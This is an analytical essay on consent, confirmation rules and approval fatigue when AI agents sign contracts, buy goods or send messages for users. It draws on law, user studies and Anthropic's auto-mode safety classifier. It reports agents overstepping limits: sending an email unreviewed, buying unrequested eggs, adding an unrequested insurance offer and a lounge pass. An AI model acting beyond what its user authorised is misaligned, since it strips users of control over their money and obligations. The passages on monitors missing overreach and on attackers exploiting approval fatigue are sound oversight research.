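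Mistakes by the user are the only kind § 10(2) covers, although the Future of Privacy Forum suggests they are an additional kind. The section applies when a person makes a mistake while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person" and that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. A typical case is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website, which accepts the order without showing it to them to check. The official comment limits the section to human error and leaves errors by electronic agents to other rules, so it doesn't cover the mug example, where the customer's own software made the error.

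One argument for the wider reading is that UETA attributes the acts of a person's software to that person, so a court might attribute the software's errors to them as well. This reading conflicts with the comment, and it would seldom help the user anyway, because it is the seller's software that must offer a chance to correct the error. A confirmation page on the seller's website offers that chance, even if the agent clicks straight through it.

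A court could also treat the shopping agent as the electronic agent of "another person", namely the company that runs it. This reading makes sense if a shop runs its own assistant and a customer types the wrong quantity into it, but less sense if the agent's company and the seller are separate businesses. Section 10(2) requires the customer to notify the other person and return what they received from that person, and the company that runs the agent did not send the mugs.

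The broadband user would lose on any of these readings. Section 10(2) protects only someone who has not used or received any benefit from the deal, and this user has had three months of internet access.

Section 10(1) may be more useful for agents' purchases, because it covers errors by machines as well as people. It applies where the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the first may avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. Suppose a shop has agreed with a user to check orders against signed mandates, but it skips the check and accepts an order for two pairs of sneakers when the mandate allows one. The user would have a good argument for avoiding the order. The user could not avoid an exit fee this way unless the procedure checked for exit fees.

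Where neither paragraph applies, the user has to rely on the general law of mistake. As Stern and Greenwood summarise it, the mistake must concern a basic assumption and have a material effect that harms the mistaken party, who must not have borne the risk of it. Either the other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. In their example, an agent books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. The hotel might have had reason to know of the mistake if the agent had mentioned the Texas conference when booking. The broadband order contained no such clue.

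### Whether a reversible commitment needs consent

Suppose a contract meets all four conditions. The agent tells the user about it at once, and for 14 days the user can leave at no cost to anyone. Did the agent need permission to sign it?

One argument that the agent doesn't need to ask first is that a user who can cancel within 14 days has gained a choice and lost nothing. The contract is like an offer held open for those 14 days, and the user makes the real decision at the end, when they know the terms. Asking beforehand would have taken up their time, and a good offer might have expired before they answered.

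This argument works for a contract that lapses unless the user accepts it. Under most cancellation rights, however, a user who does nothing remains bound. Since very few people cancel, the agent's choice will usually become permanent. If the user never saw the report, their silence is not even ratification, let alone prior consent.

Another objection is that the agent acted without the user's permission, however easy the commitment is to cancel. Suppose a neighbour borrows a car overnight without asking, then returns it washed and with a full tank. The owner slept through it and has lost nothing, but the neighbour still used the car without permission. In the same way, a refund makes up for the user's loss, but it doesn't mean the user permitted the commitment.

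This objection is correct about consent, although many users would reasonably care little about a contract they could cancel for free. Those users can give permission in advance: "You may sign up for anything I can cancel free of charge for 14 days, if you tell me the same day." They have then knowingly left the choice of contract to the agent. Such a broad permission is sensible because a bad choice does less damage if it can be reversed. In Armesto and Kolb's formula, reversibility lowers the severity of the action, so the agent can be less certain that it has permission.

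However, the agent must be right that the user can cancel. In the EU, a user can normally return a sweater but has no right to withdraw from a hotel booking for a specific weekend. An agent that booked the hotel on the assumption that the user could withdraw would exceed its permission.

### Emails, data and sellers who rely on the deal

Many acts that look reversible have lasting effects. Suppose an agent emails a landlord to say that the user will take a flat, and the user retracts the message an hour later. If the landlord has not opened the first email, the retraction may undo the commitment completely. But the landlord may already have turned away another applicant, who has since found somewhere else. Even if the user escapes any duty to rent the flat, the landlord has then lost a tenant and may not trust the user's next message.

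Disclosed data is even harder to take back. The broadband user can withdraw the marketing permission, and the provider can delete its copy, but neither step erases what other companies have already learned. The comment on UETA's error rule describes a similar problem. A buyer who receives information by mistake can return it but not the benefit of having had access to it, so they cannot undo the deal under that rule.

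A seller may also have spent money because of the order. A tailor who has cut a suit to one customer's measurements will struggle to sell it to anyone else, and a hotel may be unable to fill a room that someone cancels the night before. The EU's exceptions protect sellers like these by denying the buyer a right of withdrawal, even if the buyer didn't know what their agent had ordered. The user therefore often has no right to cancel the purchases that are hardest to undo, and the agent has the most reason to get permission before making these.

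### What sellers bear and pass on

When Sovern asked businesses what the right to cancel had cost them, more than four-fifths of those that answered said it had cost them nothing or very little. But the cost may be low mainly because so few people use the right. If agents told users about every cancellation right and handled the cancellation for them, the right would protect more people and cost sellers more.

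Suppose each cancelled broadband order costs the provider $60 for a technician's visit and paperwork. If 2% of customers cancel, the provider can recover the cost by charging each remaining customer about $1.22. If 20% cancel, it has to charge each one $15. Customers who choose carefully would then be paying for other people's agents to sign contracts before checking them. A provider could also refuse orders from agents or charge customers who cancel, which would make the right to cancel less useful as a protection.

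Card disputes can be more expensive for sellers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that a bank that refunds a customer for an unauthorised payment can often pass the loss to the seller, unless the seller proves that the customer properly authorised the payment. It is not yet clear how a seller can prove this when an agent paid. Goodwin warns that customers who dislike what their agent chose may claim they never accepted the goods. A seller with too many disputes may face penalties or lose its ability to take cards.

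Some of these costs should fall on the company that runs the agent, which can make the agent check the terms before it orders. Goodwin notes that large sellers can shift the risk of authorisation disputes to that company by contract, but smaller sellers are less likely to have the bargaining power. A small shop could therefore have to pay for an agent's mistake even though it described its goods accurately and delivered what the agent ordered.

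## Asking first: confirmation and objection periods

If an agent checks with its user before placing an order, the shop doesn't have to absorb the cost of a mistaken one. Under a confirmation rule, the agent may not commit until the user says yes. An objection period is weaker because the agent announces a commitment and it goes ahead unless the user stops it within a set time. Both require the agent to tell the user about the commitment while the user can still refuse it at no cost.

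### What a yes adds to a general permission

A user who permits an agent to order broadband for up to $40 a month lets it choose among many contracts. If the agent asks the user to confirm a particular contract, the user makes that choice instead. The agent no longer has to estimate whether its permission covers a 12-month term, because the user has seen the term. The confirmation is also more recent than the original instruction, so a user who has since signed a lease in another city can take the move into account.

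PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) likewise notes that someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. The article describes an open standard that records the terms an agent accepts and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them.

A user's yes covers only what the agent asked about. Suppose the broadband agent had asked, "Shall I order the $40 plan?" and the user had replied, "Yes." The user would have known no more about the exit fee than before. The reply might help the provider in court, but it would add almost nothing to the original instruction as evidence that the user consented to the fee.

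For the user's yes to count as consent, the agent should name the other party and give the six facts from the notice rule. It should also say that it hasn't ordered yet, since a user may skim a message that looks like a report of finished work. Refusing should take no more effort than accepting. If the user accepts, the agent must place exactly the order it described. If the price rises to $43 while the user is thinking, the agent has to ask again.

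### Confirm, object or opt out

The European Law Institute's members adopted model rules on digital assistants in April 2025. To keep the consumer in control, Article 6 requires the assistant's supplier to implement a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let consumers opt out entirely, according to the institute's summary at the launch. The rules have 25 articles with commentaries, and their drafters hope that legislators will draw on them, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025).

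The confirmation and objection models differ most when the user doesn't answer, so a supplier choosing between them is also choosing who bears the consequences of an unread message. If the agent's message about a broadband offer arrives while the user is on a long flight, the confirmation model leaves the user without broadband and perhaps having missed a good offer, while the objection model leaves them with a 12-month contract.

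"Opt out entirely" could mean opting out of the checks, which would let the assistant make contracts without asking or announcing them, as under a very broad mandate. It could also mean opting out of automated contracting, which would stop the assistant from making contracts for the consumer at all. The second reading protects consumers who opt out, but if a supplier could satisfy the article by offering only this option, everyone who left the setting alone could still end up with contracts they had never heard of.

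Busch, one of the rules' four drafters, has since suggested that EU law should treat these arrangements differently. Light disclosure rules may be enough where the consumer reviews each transaction, because the consumer has a last chance to catch a bad term. Where the agent acts alone, Busch wants stricter design requirements, and possibly "circuit-breakers" that make the agent ask for fresh confirmation above a certain value or for certain kinds of product.

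### When silence counts as agreement

The objection model treats silence as a yes, which contract law generally does not. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that if he heard no more, he would consider the horse his at £30 15s. The nephew wanted to sell but never replied, and the court held that there had been no sale because the uncle could not impose a duty to answer.

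An agent's user can decide what their own silence will mean, unlike the uncle, who was trying to decide for his nephew. If a user tells an agent, "Warn me two days before you renew anything, and go ahead if I don't reply," and then doesn't reply to a warning, the agent can rely on that instruction. The user is more like the nephew if the agent follows the same rule only because it is in the supplier's terms of service.

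The philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions for consent by silence in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976). In his example, the chairman of a company board announces a new meeting time and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have agreed, provided they know that their consent is in question and have a definite, reasonable period in which to object. Objecting must also be fairly easy and must not have extremely harmful consequences for the person who objects.

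A chairman who treats silence as consent can see that the board members are in the room, but an agent often can't tell whether its user has seen a message. Suppose users read 60 of every 100 announcements before the deadline and object to six of them. The agent then proceeds with 94 commitments. In 54 of these cases the user read the announcement and didn't object, and in the other 40, or 43%, the user hadn't read it. The agent could extend the deadline whenever a message remains unopened, although a user may open a message without reading it.

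An objection period therefore works best when the user has already given most of the permission, as with a renewal on unchanged terms, especially one the user can still cancel afterwards. It is a poor way to obtain consent to a first contract with a $150 exit fee, because nearly all of the consent would have to come from the user's silence.

### The button that says you must pay

EU law already requires consumers to explicitly acknowledge that an online order obliges them to pay. Under Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, a button that places the order must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. Otherwise, the contract does not bind the consumer.

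The EU's Court of Justice applied this strictly in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022). A customer had booked hotel rooms through Booking.com by pressing a button whose German label meant "complete booking". He didn't turn up, and the hotel charged him a cancellation fee. The court held that only the words on the button mattered, however clear the rest of the page was. It left the German courts to decide whether "booking" necessarily implied payment.

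The seller must comply with the rule, but it isn't obvious that a correctly labelled button is enough when an agent presses it. If the agent is merely the consumer's tool, its press is the consumer's acknowledgement, and the button satisfies the rule. But the label is meant to make the person who will pay stop and think, and that person may not see it when an agent places the order. If the law requires a human acknowledgement, the seller needs the agent's company to show the user a final screen and pass on proof of the answer.

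Busch points out that an agent ordering through a direct connection between computer systems bypasses the page with the order button, so the seller cannot follow the button rule literally. Busch suggests that the law may need to make clear that an agent can acknowledge the obligation to pay, and that the shared technical standards for such orders could include steps for obtaining consent. Letting agents give this acknowledgement would give sellers certainty, but it would also remove the only step in the order meant to guarantee a person's attention. It therefore makes most sense where the user has already approved a price.

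Even when a human confirms an order, the confirmation covers only the duty to pay. Someone who presses "order with obligation to pay" has acknowledged the $40 a month, but may not know about the arbitration or marketing terms.

The rules may change, because the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists AI agents acting on people's behalf among the subjects the Act addresses. A separate proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, and the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce paperwork for sellers while maintaining consumer protection. Parliament and the Council, which must both agree, have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

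### An email sent without a preview

Some people want an agent to check with them even after they have told it to act. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech who used OpenClaw, the tool that created Jack Luo's dating profile. All had used ChatGPT before the study, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent.

Each student gave OpenClaw five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. It had to find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, write and send an email asking a professor for clarification, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. The documents were fictitious and the email account was a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent on seven five-point scales and described the most confusing or risky aspect.

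OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. Trust averaged 3.10 on this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 on the other four. The wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 on this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 on the others. This wish was statistically significantly stronger than on all four other tasks, and trust was significantly lower than on three of them.

High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. The researchers considered the submission check the most consequential task, since a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong file for a grade. Yet trust averaged 3.80, and the wish for approval was the lowest of all, at 2.40. OpenClaw only identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting, which wasn't possible with the email.

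All 20 students said the lack of confirmation was the riskiest part of the email task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning the user regrets that the agent did something they would not have authorised, rather than that it made an error. A milder version appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file in their folder. One complained that it had "failed to mention" this.

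One participant, P18, admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

P18's complaint doesn't quite fit the definition of delegation regret, because P18 had authorised the agent to send an email but had not approved this particular text. Someone who tells a human assistant to "write to the professor and send it" has arguably left the wording to the assistant, and a person can regret an act they permitted. So P18's regret doesn't prove that consent was missing, but is better evidence of what users expect "send it" to mean. If they commonly expect to see a draft first, an agent shouldn't treat the instruction as permission to send the email without showing them one.

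The email was irreversible, reached another person, and affected how a professor might see the student. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate such features, so the study can't show which mattered most. Every student also did the tasks in the same order. The email task was rated least successful, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the work. None of the scales measured regret directly, and asking about the riskiest aspect invites complaints.

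The students were also reacting to a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without a preview, which not every agent does. Pochampally and colleagues expect stronger reactions from less technical people and when the stakes are real. This is plausible, but users might also grow tired of previews after sending a hundred emails through an agent. The researchers suggest following users over time to see whether the regret fades.

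The researchers chose these 20 students from 64 they had surveyed, only 6% of whom preferred full delegation. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) describes European research that found similar reluctance. Consumers seem comfortable with advice from AI, but most are not ready to give an agent control of their money.

### Which commitments need a question

An agent should normally ask before making a commitment that is hard to reverse, such as booking a hotel room for a fixed date or signing a contract with a large exit fee, because the user can't correct a bad choice later. It should also ask before making a commitment that affects other people, such as a landlord who turns away another applicant, because those people never chose to rely on the agent's judgement.

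Advance permission can replace asking first in both cases if it is specific enough. A user who dictates an email word for word and says "send it now" doesn't need a preview. A user who has permitted the agent to buy non-refundable concert tickets has already decided to take that risk.

An agent must always ask before making a commitment that goes beyond the user's request, because it has no permission to make it. Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to search for eggs, so it should have asked him before buying them, even if the shop would have taken them back. But the agent needn't ask about an extra that it can decline without disadvantaging the user. For example, it should untick the marketing box and tell the user that it has done so.

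A spending threshold like Busch's circuit-breaker is easy to program, but whether it works depends on what the agent counts. A $100 threshold would stop the broadband order if the agent counted all 12 monthly payments, which total $480, but not if it counted only the first payment of $40. A dollar threshold would not catch the arbitration clause, so the agent also needs a rule about giving up rights.

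Pochampally and colleagues propose settings for each type of action. A user might have the agent always ask before sending emails, never ask before searching files, and ask once about saving files and remember the answer. The researchers warn that people faced with too many settings may choose ones that are far too permissive or too strict just to get it over with. Settings by type are also crude, since they treat an email to a landlord, which can create a duty, the same as a reminder the user emails to themselves, which cannot. Such settings are still a reasonable starting point if the agent may ask more often than they require but never less often.

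Every question uses some of the user's attention. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that the Digital Fairness Act's off switches for addictive features will repeat the experience of cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate. Agents could also repeat it by causing approval fatigue, in which users give each request less attention as requests pile up. An agent can limit this fatigue by finishing its research first and then asking all its questions in one message.

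### The question the broadband agent should have asked

Suppose the broadband agent compared five providers and found one that charged $48 a month with no minimum term or exit fee. Before ordering anything, it could have shown the user this:

> I haven't ordered anything yet. The cheapest plan, from Provider A, is $40 a month for 12 months, or $480 in total.
>
> - Leaving early costs $150.
> - I found no terms on what happens after 12 months.
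> - You couldn't take a dispute to court. It would go to a private arbitrator. All five providers require this.
> - I unticked a box that would have let the provider use your data for marketing.
>
> Provider B charges $48 a month and lets you leave at any time for free. The other points are the same. It costs less if you stay for under 10 months.
>
> **Order A and pay $40 a month** | **Order B and pay $48 a month** | **Order neither** | **Read the contracts**

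The figure is 10 months because a customer near the end of the 12 months can avoid the exit fee by continuing to pay. Provider A then costs $480, the same as 10 months with Provider B.

A user who expects to move out after three months would choose Provider B and pay $144 instead of $270. The original agent had found the cheapest plan for someone who stayed all year, but it didn't know how long this user would stay. If it had asked, the user could have told it, even if it couldn't see their calendar.

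A user who chose Provider A on this screen would have consented to the 12-month term and the exit fee, since they knew both figures and had a real alternative. They would also have accepted arbitration knowingly, although they could avoid it only by going without broadband. Their consent would not cover a $200 charge for returning the router late that the agent had missed. The user could find such a charge through the link to the contracts, but they would have little reason to look, because the agent's list of drawbacks appears complete.

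If the user doesn't answer, the agent should order nothing. If the user chooses "Order neither", the agent should not keep proposing the same plan. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, and such attempts are even harder to justify when the agent is working for the user.

An objection period might suit the same user a year later. Suppose they chose Provider A and told the agent to handle renewals unless they objected. When Provider A offers to renew with no minimum term, the agent could write, "Your broadband will continue at $40 a month from 1 March, and you can leave at any time for free. I'll accept this on 27 February unless you reply 'stop'." The user knows the service and chose this way of handling renewals, and if they miss the message, they can still cancel at no cost.

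## How much attention each safeguard costs

A user may spend two minutes choosing between two broadband plans, which is worthwhile when the decision involves several hundred dollars. But an agent that asks about every purchase, renewal and email takes up hours of its user's month, and the user may answer less carefully as the questions pile up. The oversight burden is the time and attention a user gives to supervising an agent, plus the resulting delay. Much of the evidence about it comes from programmers, whose agents can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

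### What programmers approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 2% of an agent's requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. To find out whether people read the prompts, researchers have to slip in a request that everyone should refuse.

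Anthropic tested whether users refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

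About 17% of testers stopped the dangerous command early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue can explain the drop, but not the low rate at the start, when testers had seen few prompts.

These were coding commands in a test environment, not purchases. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and a shell command is much harder to understand than "Leaving early costs $150." Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it had decided to make auto mode the default. The experiment is good evidence that people approve technical commands without much scrutiny, but we can learn little from it about how many bad purchases they would approve.

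### A simulated day of errands

Reviewers did much better in an experiment with everyday actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 Americans who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the agent's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

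Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. About two-thirds refused the insurance, and about two-thirds refused the lounge pass. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds on each.

Several things probably helped these participants do better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the session was short. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants saw them often enough to keep checking. A user whose agent makes one bad purchase in 50 has much less reason to stay alert.

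The 59.6% is also only an approximate catch rate, because approving an unrequested action may not be a mistake. Nobody had asked the agent to call the airport to confirm the flight, but 88% of these participants approved the call, and many may have wanted it.

Yan also tested standing rules. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Their rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group did not reliably save time after counting the time spent setting the rules. The group also blocked only about 40% of the seven unrequested actions.

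The rules did so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. That sent most of the unrequested actions back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of those. A mandate saves attention only when it decides whether the agent may act without prompting the user. Yan expects standing rules to save more time over a longer period, since users set them once while prompts recur.

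### Five warnings a day

Fatigue can set in before people have seen hundreds of prompts. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) asked people to download and evaluate three phone apps each weekday for three weeks. Participants saw about five permission warnings a day on average, and roughly a third of the warnings listed a risky permission. The researchers counted how often people cancelled the installation in response to a risky warning.

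Among the 102 people in the analysis, that rate fell from 87% to 64% over the three weeks. It fell to 55% for people who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. People were also more attentive again after a day without warnings.

The group with changing warnings stayed more careful than the other group, which suggests that people had partly stopped noticing a message they had seen many times. Some participants may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, but this was equally true of both groups. An agent would vary its messages naturally if it began each one with the most important fact about the contract instead of "Shall I go ahead?"

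### From fatigue to blanket permission

People who are tired of prompts can also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval had played a part in 80. It argues that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. Users learn nothing from such a prompt and are more likely to switch off the next one.

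A permission that someone grants to stop interruptions can far outlast the task that prompted it. Li and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent search files without asking, to find prices in a sales folder. The same permission later allows it to search the user's whole home directory. If a user taps "always allow purchases" while ordering groceries, the software also lets the agent sign a 12-month broadband contract. But the user was thinking about groceries and wanted the prompts to stop, so they probably did not knowingly leave the choice of a broadband contract to the agent.

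Past approvals are weak evidence of consent for the same reason. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed another 115. How closely these users checked an agent depended partly on time pressure and the task's importance. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If a user has approved five contracts in a row that had exit fees, an agent should not infer that the user doesn't mind exit fees.

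Attackers may also exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Perplexity and Anthropic consider it a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause it. For example, a dishonest seller could make an agent ask its user about ten trivial options before the one that matters.

In the same document, Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of checking each step. This works only if they can see what the agent is doing. Someone who leaves a shopping agent running in the background cannot interrupt an order they don't know about.

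### The price of reading everything

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would need to read the full privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year for each site. The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes 10 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The average person visited an estimated 1,462 sites a year. Reading all the policies would have taken about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, although the paper's conclusion gives 201 hours a year.

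McDonald and Cranor then estimated the monetary value of this time. They valued an hour at work at twice the average wage, because an employer also pays overheads, and an hour at home at a quarter of the wage, in line with studies of what people will pay to save leisure time. At 2008 wages, these rates were $35.86 and $4.48 an hour. The total was $3,534 per person and $781 billion for the country, compared with about $21 billion for all US online advertising in 2007.

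The figures are old and rest on rough estimates of how many sites people visited, but they show how small tasks add up. Someone can reasonably spend ten minutes on one important policy, but nobody can do so 1,462 times a year. An agent's questions add up in the same way, so a designer needs a way to decide which are worth asking.

### When a question pays for itself

The benefit of asking before a commitment depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of the commitments in question that the user would not want, d the user's catch rate, and L the loss from an unwanted commitment that goes ahead. Out of 100 commitments, 100 × p are unwanted, and the user stops a fraction d of them, saving L each time. The average saving per question is therefore p × d × L. If c is the cost of one review, asking pays when

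p × d × L > c

Rearranging this gives the lowest catch rate at which asking is worthwhile, which is c / (p × L).

Suppose a user's agent makes 200 commitments a month, or about seven a day, and 2% of them are unwanted and cost the user $60 each. Suppose also that a review takes 30 seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour. These figures are all assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

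Four of the 200 monthly commitments are unwanted, so $240 is at stake. Asking the user about all 200 takes 100 minutes, which costs $33.33, so the user must catch at least 13.9% of the unwanted commitments to break even. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 13.6%. If that rate holds for questions about purchases, which is also an assumption, the reviews save $32.64 and leave the user 69 cents worse off each month.

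The agent could instead ask only ten questions a month, about commitments that are hard to reverse, affect other people or go beyond the user's request. Each question would give more detail, like the one comparing two broadband plans, and take two minutes to answer. If the ten include three of the four unwanted deals and the user catches half of those, the questions save $90 and take $6.67 worth of the user's time.

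Alternatively, the agent acts without asking and sends a monthly digest of its actions, which takes 15 minutes to read. If the user notices half of the unwanted deals and can reverse three-quarters of those, the digest also saves $90 and costs $5.

| Method | User's time per month | Cost of time | Loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 200 | 100 minutes | $33.33 | $32.64 | –$0.69 |
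| Ask ten targeted questions | 20 minutes | $6.67 | $90.00 | +$83.33 |
| Send a monthly digest | 15 minutes | $5.00 | $90.00 | +$85.00 |

The targeted questions do well mainly because p, the chance that a commitment is unwanted, is higher for the ten commitments they cover. It is three in ten for those, compared with one in 50 for all 200. Each targeted question saves an average of $9 and costs 67 cents, while each of the 200 brief questions saves about 16 cents and costs about 17.

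The same calculation applies to the other safeguards. A six-fact report like the rewritten broadband message takes about 15 seconds to read, so reading 200 of them a month would cost $16.67. Writing a mandate might take 10 minutes, or $3.33, and the user does it only once. If the mandate stopped a single unwanted deal, it would save the user 18 times that amount, but it can only stop deals that break one of its limits.

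### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The catch rate matters most. With everything else unchanged, asking about all 200 commitments is the best of the three methods if the user catches more than about 49% of the unwanted ones. Yan's participants blocked 59.6%, and at that rate asking would save $143 for the same $33.33. At the 5% that Anthropic found after 50 prompts, it would save only $12.

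Nobody has measured how often consumers catch a bad purchase when they approve seven purchases a day for months and almost all are fine. Vance and colleagues showed people a similar number of warnings per day, and at the end of the study people still rejected 55% of the risky apps, even when the warning's design never changed. But a third of those warnings were for risky apps, rather than one in 50. The catch rate for routine purchases seems likely to be well below 50%, but the evidence doesn't rule out a higher one.

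The catch rate also changes with the cost of a review. A user who clicks "yes" after two seconds spends only $2.22 worth of time a month on 200 prompts, so even a 5% catch rate makes the prompts worthwhile. By this formula, a system can therefore be worthwhile even if people barely read the prompts. But those clicks make it look as though the user accepted every contract, which helps a seller in a dispute, even though the user considered hardly any of them.

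Asking is more attractive when the user's time is worth less. Under McDonald and Cranor's method, an hour at home would be worth only $5 for a user who earns $20 an hour. Asking about everything would then cost $8.33 a month and break even at a catch rate of 3.5%. The ten questions and the digest would still do much better, at less than $2 each. Asking about everything may therefore be worthwhile for some users, but while their catch rate is low, asking about less remains a better use of their time.

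An agent may not be able to pick out the risky commitments so precisely. If it had to ask 50 full questions to catch the same three unwanted deals, the user would spend 100 minutes on them, the same as on the 200 brief ones. The questions would still save $90 and take $33.33 worth of the user's time.

The digest depends on a different assumption, that the user can still reverse most of what they notice. Suppose the agent makes commitments at a steady rate over a 30-day month, and each comes with a 14-day right to cancel. Only about 47% would still be reversible when the digest arrives, and the digest would save $56 instead of $90. Sending a digest half as long every 15 days would solve most of this problem without taking any more of the user's time.

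A digest doesn't help with a commitment that the user can't reverse. The two methods therefore work best together, with the agent asking before it makes the few commitments that are hard to undo and reporting the rest in a regular digest.

### Whether an automated check can replace the user's yes

An automated check takes almost none of the user's attention, and in Anthropic's experiment one such check, auto mode, was far better than human testers at stopping harm. It blocked 937 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. Having the testers review every command as well would have raised the total only to 943, because they refused just six that auto mode allowed.

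A comparison of real sessions found a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams, so the question will also affect people who don't write code.

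In the check that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, a separate language model sees the user's messages and the action the agent is about to take. It does not see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't influence the decision. A fast filter passes most actions, and the model reasons at more length about the rest. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

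When the engineers tested the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it let 17% through. In most of the misses they examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Onora O'Neill made the same point about the parents at Alder Hey.

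So the check was weakest at judging consent, even for plainly dangerous actions. Nothing about the broadband order would have triggered a check for danger, since an ordinary company was offering common terms at the price the user had named. But whether the exit fee was acceptable depended on how long the user would stay.

Could software learn what a particular user would accept? In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), 15 people imagined themselves as shoppers with given profiles and chose whether an agent should buy clothes and hotel rooms automatically, confirm first or not buy. They disagreed a great deal. Even when the item suited the shopper, the price was normal and the shop accepted returns, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers.

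Each person's answers nevertheless followed a pattern. After training on 30 to 40 of someone's own answers, a simple statistical model typically predicted with 79% accuracy whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. At 30 seconds an answer, this training would take the user 15 to 20 minutes, about as long as one digest. But at 79% accuracy, an agent relying on the model would make about 42 errors in 200 commitments, sometimes asking needlessly and sometimes buying without permission. Training on one person's clothes shopping also did not carry over to hotels, so the user would have to train the model again for each kind of purchase.

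Better predictions would reduce the errors, but they would still not be the user's agreement. The user could give that agreement by reading the learned rules and adopting them as a mandate. Shimizu and colleagues tried a version of this. They converted each person's pattern into a short list of conditions, such as confirming first when an item is non-returnable, and gave it to 16 shopping models. Without the list, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person had not allowed it. With the list, every model improved, and the range fell to 11% to 48%.

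An automated check is more useful for deciding when to ask. Shimizu and colleagues also had a separate model check whether the product information answered the shopper's stated concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough, and ask the shopper when it didn't. When the shopping models had been told only to buy the best match, the check required about a quarter as many questions as confirming every purchase, and it stopped every purchase where the information was inadequate. The researchers had created the gaps in the information, which made them easier to detect than gaps on a real shop's website.

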